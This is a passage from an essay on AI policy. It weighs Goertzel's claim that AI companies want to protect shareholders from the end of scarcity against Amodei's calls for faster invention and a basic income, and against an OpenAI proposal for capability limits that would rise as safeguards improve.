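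Amodei's views on abundance are the best evidence against the motive Goertzel attributes to corporations. In his June essay, Amodei worried more that regulators would slow down the medicines and other technologies AI makes possible than that they would be too lenient. He also suggested a basic income, possibly funded by taxing companies or raising the tax on capital gains. A company trying to protect its shareholders from the end of scarcity would be unlikely to ask for faster invention and higher taxes on shareholders. However, a basic income depends on money surviving, and it would keep customers able to pay for AI. Frase's replicator owners would also want customers who can pay.

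OpenAI's proposal is harder to classify. Its limits would rise as safeguards improved, which fits a concern for safety. But they would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because Altman and Brockman want people to stay in control of the future as well as safe. Such limits could preserve existing companies, governments and everything else people run for as long as society chose to keep them. The strongest evidence for Goertzel's view would be a company asking to keep the limits after independent evaluators had found its AI controllable and the public wanted them raised.
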